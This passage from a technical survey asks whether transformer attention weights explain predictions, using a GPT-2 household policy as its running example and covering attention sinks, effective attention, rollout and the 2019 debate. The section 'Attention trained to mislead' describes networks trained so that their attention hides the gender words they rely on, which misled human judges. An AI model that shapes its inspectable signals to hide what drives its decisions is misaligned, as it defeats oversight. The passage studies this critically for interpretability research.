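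But a sink may do more than absorb weight. *Contribution Weights* (2026) found that in Llama-8B, the sink's value vector is short and tends to point opposite to those of ordinary tokens. Setting this vector to zero changed the direction of the heads' weakest outputs, which then lined up with the ordinary tokens. The sink had been cancelling part of what the heads copied from other tokens. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that in models that process images and text, the sink carries information about the whole input. GPT-2's first position can't collect such information, because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself.

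### What a sink does to a plot of the policy's input

The household policy's input starts with the visible objects, so the first position holds whichever object is listed first. If fine-tuning left GPT-2's attention sink in place, that object would receive a lot of attention even if it had nothing to do with the task. Li and colleagues don't report whether this happens.

If the first object in a row of 150 positions is the sink and gets a weight of 0.57, the other 149 positions share 0.43, an average of about 0.003 each. If "milk" gets ten times that average, its weight is still only 0.03, about a twentieth of the sink's. On a heat map whose colour scale runs up to the largest weight, the cell for "milk" would look almost empty, although it may be the most informative one in the row.

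A large weight can also be mistaken for influence. If the milk is listed first, many heads will seem to attend to it, and a plot of the step where the policy grabs the milk will look like convincing evidence that this attention drove the choice. We could check by moving the milk to another place in the list. If the attention stays at the first position, that position was only a sink, meaning it draws attention whatever item is there.

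Ran-Milo and colleagues left the first three layers and the last one out of their averages because sinks are weaker there. These are layers 0, 1, 2 and 11 in BertViz's numbering, and the three heads that Li and colleagues plotted are in layers 2 and 11. The sink may therefore have had little effect on their plots. Its weakness may also be part of the reason these heads were easier to read than others, in which case they would not be typical of the policy.

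A common remedy is to hide the sink's column and rescale the other weights so that they add up to 1. This makes the plot readable but hides how active the head was. Consider two heads:

| | First token | "milk" | All other tokens | "milk" after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Head B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

After rescaling, the heads look identical, but if the vectors they copy are equally long, head B takes 30 times as much from "milk". Vig and Belinkov rescaled the weights for one of their measurements. To limit this problem, they skipped every token that gave more than 90% of its attention to the first token.

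Including the attention sink in an average can also distort it. Dangal and Shakya measured how GPT-2's attention falls with distance. Attention was 91% lower at 95 tokens than at 5 tokens, but seemed only 15% lower at 100 tokens. Because of how they sampled positions, some tokens at a distance of 100 were the first token of the text, so they had to drop that distance from the analysis.

It is safer to hide the column without rescaling the rest and to print the sink's share next to the plot. In the household policy, though, hiding the column may also hide meaningful attention, because the first position holds a real object. Deleting that object from the input wouldn't help, since the next object would move into first place and probably become the sink.

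Someone training a new policy could avoid the problem by starting every input with a meaningless token. Because GPT-2's sink depends on position, it should fall on that token and leave the objects' weights easier to read. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019) suggested adding a null position to make attention easier to interpret. Xiao and colleagues later trained a small language model with such a token and found that keeping this one token was enough for stable predictions on long texts. People who monitor larger agents also have to deal with sinks, usually after the model has been trained.

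### Different weights with the same output

For long inputs, different attention weights could have produced the same head output. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) proves this with a fairly short argument. Suppose a position can attend to n tokens. In GPT-2 small, each token has a value vector vⱼ of 64 numbers, and the head computes r = Σ aⱼ vⱼ, where aⱼ is the weight on token j.

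1. Change each weight by some amount dⱼ. The output r stays the same if Σ dⱼ vⱼ = 0. This is a set of 64 linear equations, one for each number in the value vectors.
2. The new weights must still add up to 1, so Σ dⱼ = 0, which is one more equation.
3. There are n unknowns and at most 65 independent equations. If n is larger than 65, there are solutions other than zero, and they form a space of at least n − 65 dimensions.
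4. The softmax gives every visible token a weight above zero. If we make the changes small enough, all the new weights aⱼ + dⱼ are positive too, so they are a valid set of attention weights.

Infinitely many such sets of weights give the same r, so the later layers receive the same vectors and the policy's action probabilities are identical. This condition is stricter than the one in the experiments on adversarial attention, where very different weights only have to lead to nearly the same prediction.

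With GPT-2's causal mask, the argument applies from the 66th position onwards. On an input of 150 tokens, the weights in the last row can change in at least 85 independent directions without affecting the output. But if a head gives nearly all its weight to one token, the changes may have to be tiny, because the other weights are close to zero and a larger change in most directions would make one of them negative.

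A smaller case shows how much the weights can differ. Let the value vectors have just one number, so that three tokens are enough, and let the values be −1, 0 and 1. We can then add any multiple of (1, −2, 1) to the weights, because these changes add up to zero and so does their effect on the output:

| | Token 1 (value −1) | Token 2 (value 0) | Token 3 (value 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed weights | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
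| Alternative weights | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.30 |

The thickest line goes to token 1 in the first row and to token 2 in the second, but the head copies nothing from token 2.

### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no influence on the output. Their method takes all the changes that satisfy Σ dⱼ vⱼ = 0, which form the null space of the value vectors, and subtracts the weights' projection onto that space. They call the remainder effective attention. Every set of weights with the same output has the same effective attention. In the small example, both rows of the table give

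(0.15, 0, −0.15)

which again produces an output of −0.30. Token 2, whose value is zero, now gets nothing.

Effective attention weights can be negative because the method doesn't require them to be positive or to add up to 1. It finds the smallest set of weights, measured by vector length, that gives the right output. The head added 0.20 × 1 from token 3, but the effective weight for that token is −0.15, as if the head had subtracted 0.15. So the effective weights give the right output together, but a single weight doesn't show what the head took from that token.

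*Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) explains how to compute effective attention with a singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the null space of a matrix. This is slower than reading off the weights because it has to be done for every head. In GPT-2, the projection for each row of the attention matrix must use only the value vectors that the row's position can see. Otherwise it can assign weight to tokens that the mask hides.

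In BERT, effective attention differed most from ordinary attention on separators. Brunner and colleagues found that the large peak of attention to separators in the middle layers disappeared under effective attention, so these weights had mostly not affected the output. The two measures also differed more as texts became longer. In one passage, a link between "make" and a related "them" 48 positions away stood out once the weight on separators had shrunk, though they warn against drawing conclusions from this single case.

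Sun and Marasović made a broader comparison, with BERT fine-tuned on five tasks. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the share of attention matrices with mainly vertical stripes, where many tokens attend to the same one, fell from 27.9% to 11.5%. The share with blocks, where tokens attend within their own sentence, rose from 4.5% to 32.6%. Blocks became more common on four of the five tasks but slightly rarer on the fifth, judging the sentiment of film reviews. Attention to separators decreased on most tasks, but attention to the start token did not, even though Kobayashi and colleagues had found that its contribution was small too.

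For the household policy, weight times length seems the better first choice. It works on inputs with any number of tokens, whereas effective attention is usually identical to the ordinary weights when there are 64 or fewer, even if some value vectors are tiny. The entries of weight times length also refer to vectors that the head actually added. Effective attention is more useful for checking whether a striking pattern on a long input could be changed without any effect.

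Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, wanted a version that people could still read as shares. Their "efficient attention" removes only what it can while keeping the sum of the weights at 1. In the small example, it gives weights of 0.48, 0.33 and 0.18, which add up to 1 apart from rounding. In four text-classification tasks, replacing the original weights with efficient attention left the predictions almost unchanged, though the models were small and not transformers. Naim and Asher's proof that efficient attention is never negative is wrong. With the same values of −1, 0 and 1, weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 become 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15.

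### The weights the model actually computed

In their proof, Brunner and colleagues start from a head's output and work out which weights could have produced it. But a head computes its weights from queries and keys, which limits the weights it can produce. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that the proof ignores this computation.

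Queries and keys have only 64 numbers each, so a head's table of scores can have a rank of at most 64. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each of a set of film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. The head could not have produced any of these alternatives, because they all needed a table of higher rank. A rough count suggests why alternatives that the head could produce are hard to find. If the keys and values stay fixed, a row can change only through the 64 numbers of its query, and keeping the 64 numbers of the output the same generally fixes all of those. Bhardwaj and colleagues still conclude that the weights are not guaranteed to be unique, since queries and keys could change together.

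The plotted weights are the ones the model computed, whatever alternatives exist. A weight of 0.9 on "milk" means that the head's query matched the key for "milk" much better than the other keys, which can help someone study how the head selects objects.

Alternative weights that give the same output are a problem for the claim that the policy grabbed the milk because the weight on it was 0.9. If that weight could have been 0.4, with the other weights adjusted to keep the head's output the same, then the action did not require a weight of 0.9. The head's output might still have been necessary, and changing it in an experiment can test this.

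## How information mixes across layers

In the household policy, layer 11, head 4 gave "milk" a large weight at the step where the policy grabbed the milk. But by layer 11, the vector at the "milk" position no longer represented only that word, because eleven earlier layers had added their outputs to it.

Some of this added information comes from other tokens. The goal follows the observation in the policy's input, so heads in earlier layers can copy information about the visible objects into the vectors at the goal words. By layer 11, the vector at the goal word "milk" might include where the milk is in the room. A head that attends to "milk" could be copying the location rather than the name, and the attention plot would look the same in either case.

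### How much of a word is left

Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT on 408 passages with an average of 58 tokens. They used gradients to find how strongly the vector at each position responds to a small change in each input token. For the vector eⱼ at position j, the contribution of input token xᵢ is

‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖

so the contributions of all tokens add up to 1. The share of a position's own token shrank quickly:

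| After layer | Median contribution of the position's own token | Positions where another token contributes more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

If all 58 tokens contributed equally, each would have 1.7%, so a word still stands out at its own position after 12 layers. Brunner and colleagues also recovered the right word from the final vector 93% of the time, using a trained linear map followed by a search for the closest token in the same passage. The word "milk" under a line in a late layer therefore usually still identifies the position, but it is a poor description of everything a head might copy from there.

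These percentages measure sensitivity to small changes, which isn't quite the same as the amount of information stored. They also come from a model without a causal mask, so they may not hold for GPT-2.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention in late layers back to the input tokens. Both begin by averaging the weights of all heads in a layer into one matrix, W. They then average W with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual stream's copy of each position's own vector:

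A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices over all L layers:

R = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

The entry in row i and column j of R is a sum over every path from position i in the last layer back to input token j. Each path contributes the product of the shares along it.

As an example, take the toy head's attention matrix as layer 1 and add a second layer, in which the last token attends mainly to "see milk". Each row lists the shares of "goal milk", "see milk" and "see apple":

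| Row | W, layer 1 | A, layer 1 | W, layer 2 | A, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goal milk | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| see milk | (0.80, 0.20, 0) | (0.40, 0.60, 0) | (0.20, 0.80, 0) | (0.10, 0.90, 0) |
| see apple | (0.73, 0.18, 0.09) | (0.365, 0.09, 0.545) | (0.10, 0.80, 0.10) | (0.05, 0.40, 0.55) |

The last row of A in layer 2 says how to combine the three rows of A in layer 1:

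0.05 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.40 × (0.40, 0.60, 0) + 0.55 × (0.365, 0.09, 0.545) = (0.41, 0.29, 0.30)

In layer 2, the last token attends eight times as much to "see milk" as to "goal milk". Attention rollout still gives "goal milk" the largest share, because layer 1 had already copied much of it into the other two positions.

Attention flow uses the same matrices but treats them as a network of pipes, where each entry is the capacity of one pipe. For each input token, it computes the maximum flow between the last position and that token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. From the last position to "goal milk", the paths through positions 1, 2 and 3 can carry 0.05, 0.40 and 0.365, for a total of 0.815. The same calculation gives 0.49 for "see milk" and 0.545 for "see apple". These numbers don't add up to 1, because the flow for each token is computed separately, with the full capacity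 of the network available. Attention flow is much slower, since its computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

### Agreement with ablation and gradients

To test the two methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. For example, the verb after "the key to the cabinets" should be singular because it agrees with "key". The model used GPT-2's type of layer without the causal mask, and was right 96% of the time.

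They compared the attention scores with two other measures of a token's importance. One was blank-out, a form of ablation that replaces a token with an "unknown" marker and records how much the probability of the correct answer changes. The other was the gradient of the output with respect to the token. The table gives average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences:

| | Blank-out, layer 1 | Blank-out, layer 3 | Blank-out, layer 6 | Gradient, layer 6 |
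|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow agreed with blank-out far better than raw attention did. But raw attention in the first layer did almost as well as either, presumably because each vector there still represents a single word. The results varied a lot between sentences, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.5.

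The advantage of rollout and flow over raw attention nearly disappeared in a pre-trained model. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the correlations with gradients in the last layer were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The household policy is also a fine-tuned pre-trained model, so this result may apply to it better than the verb task result does, although it comes from only 100 examples.

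### What rollout leaves out

Rollout assumes that attention and the residual stream contribute equally. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) calls this assumption unjustified, and measurements in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) contradict it. In the models the 2021 paper examined, other tokens contributed well below half of a position's new vector.

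This share can determine which token has the largest value. If attention gets a share of 0.2 and the identity 0.8 in the toy example, the last row of R changes from (0.41, 0.29, 0.30) to (0.17, 0.16, 0.67). "See apple" now has the largest value by a wide margin, although the attention weights are the same.

Rollout also ignores the value vectors, so a large weight on an attention sink counts as a large influence even if the head copies almost nothing from it. It ignores the feed-forward layers and the action layer too. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that, for image models, rollout gives the same scores whichever class the model predicts. For a policy, the scores for "grab milk" and "open the fridge" would be identical, and they can't show whether a token made an action more or less likely.

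Later methods put some of these parts back. Value Zeroing, the method proposed in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, covers a whole layer:

1. Set one token's value vector to zero in every head of the layer.
2. Keep all queries and keys, so that the attention weights stay the same.
3. Run the rest of the layer, including the feed-forward part, and measure how much the output at another position changes.

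The paper tested this on BERT with sentences such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", where BERT had to fill in "do" and the deciding word is "pictures". Raw attention weights picked out the deciding words less well than random scores. Multiplying the weights by the lengths of the copied vectors helped a lot. But a partial correction can be more misleading than a simpler one. When the residual stream and normalisation were added, BERT seemed unable to use the deciding words at all. They stood out again once the paper's method included the feed-forward layer as well.

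*Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) extends the vector-length method to feed-forward layers, in both causal models and models like BERT. However, lengths and distances have no sign.

Methods that work backwards from the output do have a sign. The simplest is gradient × input, which scores token i as

sᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ) · xᵢ

where f is the output to explain. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the value of f and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, using fixed rules, until it reaches the tokens. For a policy, f could be the score of "grab milk" minus the score of "grab apple". A positive sᵢ would then favour the milk and a negative one the apple. Bastings and Filippova prefer such methods to attention weights because they follow the whole computation from the input to the prediction.

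Recent evaluations suggest that working backwards often helps, but not always. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared several methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Its faithfulness score is the model's result after recovering the tokens that a method ranks highest, minus its result after masking them, so higher is better:

| | Factual knowledge | Reading comprehension | Sentiment of film reviews |
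|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |

Gradient × input was clearly better on factual knowledge, about equal on reading comprehension and worse on sentiment. The paper's own method, which also propagates a target back through the layers, scored highest on all three tasks.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 language model failures from four benchmarks, including one for agents. Changing the tokens that LRP ranked highest fixed the error in every case, while using plain gradients to choose the tokens left some errors unfixed. This is probably the more relevant test for explaining a policy's mistakes.

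All these comparisons depend on imperfect measures. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that gradients describe tiny changes to the input, while people usually want to know what happens when a whole word changes. Masking changes whole words, but it can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. Some methods concentrate their scores on a few tokens while others spread them out, so a test may remove different amounts of text for each. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this by adjusting the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount of information.

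### Rollout with mean pooling

For a mean-pooled policy, the natural summary of R is the average of each column. In the toy example, these averages are 0.62 for "goal milk", 0.28 for "see milk" and 0.10 for "see apple". The corresponding values in the last row are 0.41, 0.29 and 0.30.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, applied this kind of summary to mean-pooled transformers that predict a person's age from 72 medical measurements. As they added layers, the rows of R became almost identical. The gap between the two most different rows, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.17 with three layers to 0.0008 with eleven. In a deep model of this kind, tracing back from any final position gives nearly the same result.

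But this common row only roughly indicated which measurements mattered to the predictions. When Biccari and colleagues compared it with gradient-based scores, the two methods shared between two and five of their top six measurements, and the rank correlation over all 72 was close to zero. If the household policy is similar, rollout might identify a few important objects but shouldn't be used to rank the rest.

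GPT-2 has a causal mask, which their models did not, and this creates a further problem. The mask forces the first row of R to put all its weight on the first token. If the rows become more alike with depth, the other rows must therefore shift their weight towards the first token too. Abnar and Zuidema warned that masking would bias both of their methods towards early tokens.

The bias is large. If every head spread its attention evenly over the tokens the mask allows, the column averages in the toy example would be 0.59, 0.27 and 0.15, so most of the 0.62 for "goal milk" comes from the mask rather than from learned attention. With 12 layers and 150 tokens, uniform attention gives the first token 64% of the total. In the household policy, that token is the first object in the list.

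Abnar and Zuidema recommend normalising for the number of tokens each position can attend to. A simple version divides each column average by its value under even attention. In the toy example, this gives 1.06, 1.04 and 0.67, so the two milk tokens have almost equal scores.

*AtMan* (2023) shows that rollout can go wrong in other ways on causal models. On a model that generates text about images, rollout produced large false peaks at the last two image patches, possibly because of the mask. On a reading-comprehension dataset, rollout had an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which changes attention and measures the effect on the output.

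### One task, many attention patterns

Even a perfect method of tracing attention would describe only one of the ways a transformer can do a task. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied this with Dyck languages, which consist of balanced brackets of several types. For example, "[()]" is balanced but "([)]" is not. To predict which closing bracket can come next, a model has to know the type of the last unmatched open bracket. Earlier researchers had reported heads that attend to that bracket, as one would expect.

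Wen and colleagues proved that this isn't necessary. Matched pairs don't affect what can come next, so a model that works at any length has to make their contributions cancel. Otherwise, a long enough run of matched pairs would drown out the unmatched brackets. For a two-layer transformer, they show that this leads to a condition on the attention scores. For each matched pair,

score(q, opening bracket) − score(q, closing bracket)

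must be the same for every closing bracket q from which the head attends. The head then weights the two brackets in a fixed ratio, and their value vectors can cancel.

The head can meet this condition even if it gives every position the same weight, so it doesn't need to favour the last unmatched bracket. The vectors for matched brackets cancel, leaving the sum of the vectors for the unmatched ones, and the feed-forward layer uses this sum to identify the last unmatched bracket. Wen and colleagues trained models with attention fixed to be uniform, and these were more than 99% accurate.

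The proof assumes that the first layer's output depends only on a bracket's type and nesting depth. It also assumes that training minimises the squared error perfectly at every length, whereas behaviour cloning uses a logarithmic loss. The construction needs a deeper feed-forward part than a GPT-2 layer has. A second theorem covers models that are only nearly optimal on sequences of limited length, where matched pairs must approximately cancel. Wen and colleagues argue that larger transformers can only have more solutions, because extra layers can pass their input on unchanged.

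To test whether training finds these solutions, Wen and colleagues trained small two-layer models from 40 random starting points. The models were at least 97% accurate, but their attention patterns differed by an average of 2.20 (the sum of squared differences between two attention matrices), compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. The difference fell to 0.24 when they forced the first layer into the simple form that the theorem assumes, with one particular encoding of the brackets, so a strict enough design can make attention patterns consistent.

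Readable attention patterns can also be misleading. In one experiment, a one-layer model learned to copy its input with over 90% accuracy. Its head seemed to attend only to closing brackets, which looks like a rule but doesn't explain the copying. The residual stream can carry each bracket straight to the output without using the head.

Inspecting parameters instead of attention has the same problem. Wen and colleagues proved that two transformers made by deleting parameters from a sufficiently large random transformer can share an identical weight matrix and still compute different functions. They warn against drawing conclusions from one head or one matrix, but they don't rule out understanding a model by studying how its parts work together.

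Policies fine-tuned from GPT-2 all start from the same parameters, so their attention patterns may vary less than those of Wen and colleagues' models. Li and colleagues' policy without pre-training did not start from those parameters, so there is little reason to expect its heads to resemble those in the plots, yet it did slightly better on familiar tasks.

Mean pooling works like a final head that gives every position the same weight, so the household policy could also easily use the kind of solution found in the bracket task. Suppose the goal asks for a milk and a pancake in the fridge, and the history includes putting the pancake there. The final vectors at "milk" and "pancake" in the goal could push the policy towards grabbing each item, while the vectors in the history push equally hard against grabbing a pancake. The pushes for and against the pancake would cancel in the average, and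 the policy would grab the milk even if no head in the last layer gave "milk" a large weight.

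## Experiments on whether attention weights explain predictions

If a large attention weight on "milk" explains why a policy grabs the milk, moving that weight to another word should usually change the action. Researchers began testing this idea in 2019, and their results started a dispute that continues today.

Most of the early tests used text classifiers that were simpler than GPT-2. A typical one had a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector hₜ for each word. A single attention layer gave each vector a weight αₜ, and the classifier's prediction was

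σ(θ · Σ αₜ hₜ)

where θ is a vector of trained parameters and σ turns the resulting score into a probability. This classifier has only one set of weights for each text, directly before the output, so it is easy to change the weights and see what happens.

### Correlation, shuffling and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained such classifiers on film reviews, news, hospital records and other texts. They compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient of the prediction with respect to the word. The other was leave-one-out, the change in the prediction when the word is missing. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ:

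τ = (word pairs in the same order − word pairs in the opposite order) / all word pairs

A τ of 0.4 means that two measures rank 70% of the pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The ranges in the table cover the two classes of each task:

| Task | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | No mixing, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
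| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The last column is for a network that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Its attention weights agree with the gradients much better, probably because each vector still represents a single word. In a BiLSTM, any vector can contain information from the whole text.

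Long texts have many irrelevant words, and their more or less random ranking lowers τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but the same noise should also lower the τ between gradients and leave-one-out, which was on average more than 0.2 higher than the τ between attention and leave-one-out. Attention may still correctly pick out the few most important words, and most readers of an attention plot only want to know those.

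Next, they shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times, without changing the vectors being weighted, and recorded the median change in the prediction. In one film review, the classifier attended to "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. The median change in this probability after shuffling was only 0.006. The median change was also small for many other texts, even when one word had a very large weight.

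Finally, they searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but change the prediction by at most 0.01 (or 0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, the divergence came close to the maximum. In the film review, the adversarial weights moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the prediction was still 0.01.

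Mixing may explain why this is so easy. If the BiLSTM has spread the information that the review is negative over all its vectors, each one alone might give a score between −4.7 and −4.5, which σ turns into a probability between 0.009 and 0.011. Any set of attention weights averages these scores, so the prediction stays in this range whether the weight is on "was" or "waste".

The diabetes task was an exception. When the classifier predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention weights often changed the prediction a lot. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these records are very strong evidence, so the classifier has to attend to them. A household goal that names a single object might be similar.

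### Removing the largest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set a lower standard. They tested only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, whatever information those vectors contain. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and checked whether the classifier's top choice changed, which they call a decision flip.

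The toy head from the first section passes this test. At the last token, its largest weight is on "goal milk". Removing that weight lowers the probability of "grab milk" from 66% to 42%, so the policy grabs the apple instead. Removing the weight on "see milk" lowers the probability only to 64%.

In trained classifiers, removing the largest weight rarely had such an effect. The following results of Serrano and Smith are for networks whose last attention layer weights whole sentences, usually ten or fewer:

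| Texts | Flips after removing the largest weight | Flips after removing a random weight |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo questions, 10 topics | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| IMDB film reviews, 10 ratings | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Amazon reviews, 5 ratings | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Yelp reviews, 5 ratings | 10.4% | 3.4% |

Removing the largest attention weight has more effect than removing a random one, so attention is informative to some degree. But in more than 85% of cases, removing the largest weight doesn't change the decision. This could happen even if the classifier used the sentence with that weight, because several sentences in a review may express the same opinion.

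Serrano and Smith removed items one at a time, in ranked order, until the decision flipped. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention with ranking by gradients, which measure how strongly the decision responds to each attention weight. In every network that mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. With both rankings, a large share of the items often had to be removed. In networks without mixing, decisions flipped much sooner, and attention did about as well as gradients or better.

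They warn that decision flips may be too crude a measure for tasks with many possible outputs, such as predicting the next word, where almost any change could cause a flip. A household policy also chooses among many actions, some nearly equivalent, so changes in the action probabilities would be more informative.

### Which alternative weights are realistic

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the low correlations but objected to the adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for these weights separately for each text, without checking whether any trained network would compute them. A film review in their data averages 179 words, which the classifier reduces to a single number, so other weights unsurprisingly give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

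They ran four tests of their own with the same type of BiLSTM. The table shows the main results as F1 scores, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect:

| Network | Attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Whole film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | Learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM | Equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| No mixing | Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
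| No mixing | Its own | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| No mixing | From the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| No mixing | From an adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

A BiLSTM that had to give every word the same weight did clearly worse than one with learned attention on the diabetes task, but almost as well on film-review sentences. On two news-topic tasks, its F1 score was less than 0.01 lower. Shuffling the weights on the news tasks therefore proves little about attention in general because, as Wiegreffe and Pinter write, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". However, people also plot attention for classifiers like these, and Jain and Wallace's warning that attention may not explain predictions is justified for them.

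Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight more networks with different random seeds. The attention weights hardly varied between networks on film-review sentences, but they varied a lot on records of patients without diabetes. This makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace found on those records less remarkable. Networks with different attention weights may work differently, so the variation doesn't prove that the weights are unfaithful.

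**Adversarial training.** Instead of changing the weights of one text at a time, they trained a complete network to copy the original's predictions with different attention. Its loss for each text was

distance between predictions − λ × divergence between attention weights

where λ sets how much the difference in attention counts. On all four tasks, they found networks with an average Jensen-Shannon divergence above 0.4 that were about as accurate as the original. So realistic alternatives do exist, which supports Jain and Wallace. But the predictions usually drifted further from the original's than in the search over single texts, which had therefore exaggerated how freely attention can vary.

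*Attention is not not Explanation* also reports an experiment in which attention weights were copied into a network that processes each word separately, and the rest of that network was then trained. The network performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. Adversarial weights were much worse on every task except anaemia. Ordinary attention therefore picks out words that are useful for the task, even in a different network.

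This is good evidence that the weights contain information about the data, but it doesn't show that the BiLSTM made its decisions because of the words with high weights. The adversarial network for whole film reviews had an F1 score of 0.905, but the simpler network scored only 0.700 when it used that network's weights, less than it scored with equal weights. A network can therefore predict well even when its attention is a poor guide to which words are useful.

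### Attention trained to mislead

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained networks to hide the words they use. They chose a set of words, such as "he", "she" and "Ms.", and added a penalty to the loss:

penalty = −λ ln(1 − total attention weight on the chosen words)

With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 for a total attention weight of 0.5 and 0.01 for a weight of 0.01. The network can therefore still use the words with little penalty, as long as their attention weights are small.

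One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. The researchers had adjusted the data so that most surgeons were men and most other physicians were women, which made gender a useful clue. In another task, the network had to identify a person's gender, which the pronouns determined completely. The table shows the results before and after training with the penalty:

| Network and task | Attention to gender words | Accuracy | Accuracy with gender words removed |
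|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, profession | 50.3% → 0.08% | 96.4% → 96.4% | 93.3% |
| BERT, profession | 99.7% → under 0.001% | 97.2% → 97.1% | 95.0% |
| BERT, gender | 99.7% → under 0.001% | 100% → 99.9% | 72.8% |

For BERT, the attention figure is the largest share in any head, so checking each head separately wouldn't have exposed the trick. BERT could not have reached 99.9% on the gender task without the pronouns.

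The simpler networks learned two workarounds. The BiLSTM copied information from the gender words into neighbouring vectors before the attention layer. Even when Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining weights on the gender words to zero, it still identified gender correctly over 99% of the time. A network without mixing couldn't copy information this way, and instead learned longer vectors for the gender words. The total weight on these words fell from 99.2% to 0.8%, so a vector would have to be 124 times as long to contribute as much as before. Multiplying weights by vector lengths would reveal the longer vectors, but not the copying.

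The method didn't always work. On a sentiment task, the network without mixing lost all its accuracy above chance when the penalty was strong, and the BiLSTM lost much of its accuracy too. BERT kept nearly all of its accuracy.

The manipulated attention weights also misled people. Three graduate students looked at 50 biographies with the original attention highlighted and judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the manipulated attention, they judged that it had influenced none. They still rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for showing what drove the predictions, compared with 3.00 for the original ones. The sample was very small, but the students' answers agreed almost perfectly.

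Behaviour cloning has no such penalty, so there is no reason to suspect that training made the household policy's attention weights misleading in this way. The same workarounds could still arise, because layers routinely mix information and vectors differ in length. A small weight on a word is therefore not evidence that the word has no effect on the policy's decision.

### Attention or input attribution

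Most people in this dispute wanted to know which input words mattered for a prediction. Input attribution methods, such as gradient × input, measure this directly, so Bastings and Filippova see no good reason to use attention for it. They find it ironic that researchers evaluate attention by comparing it with gradients when they could just use the gradients. Attention needs only a forward pass through the network, and a gradient adds one backward pass and usually a single line of code.

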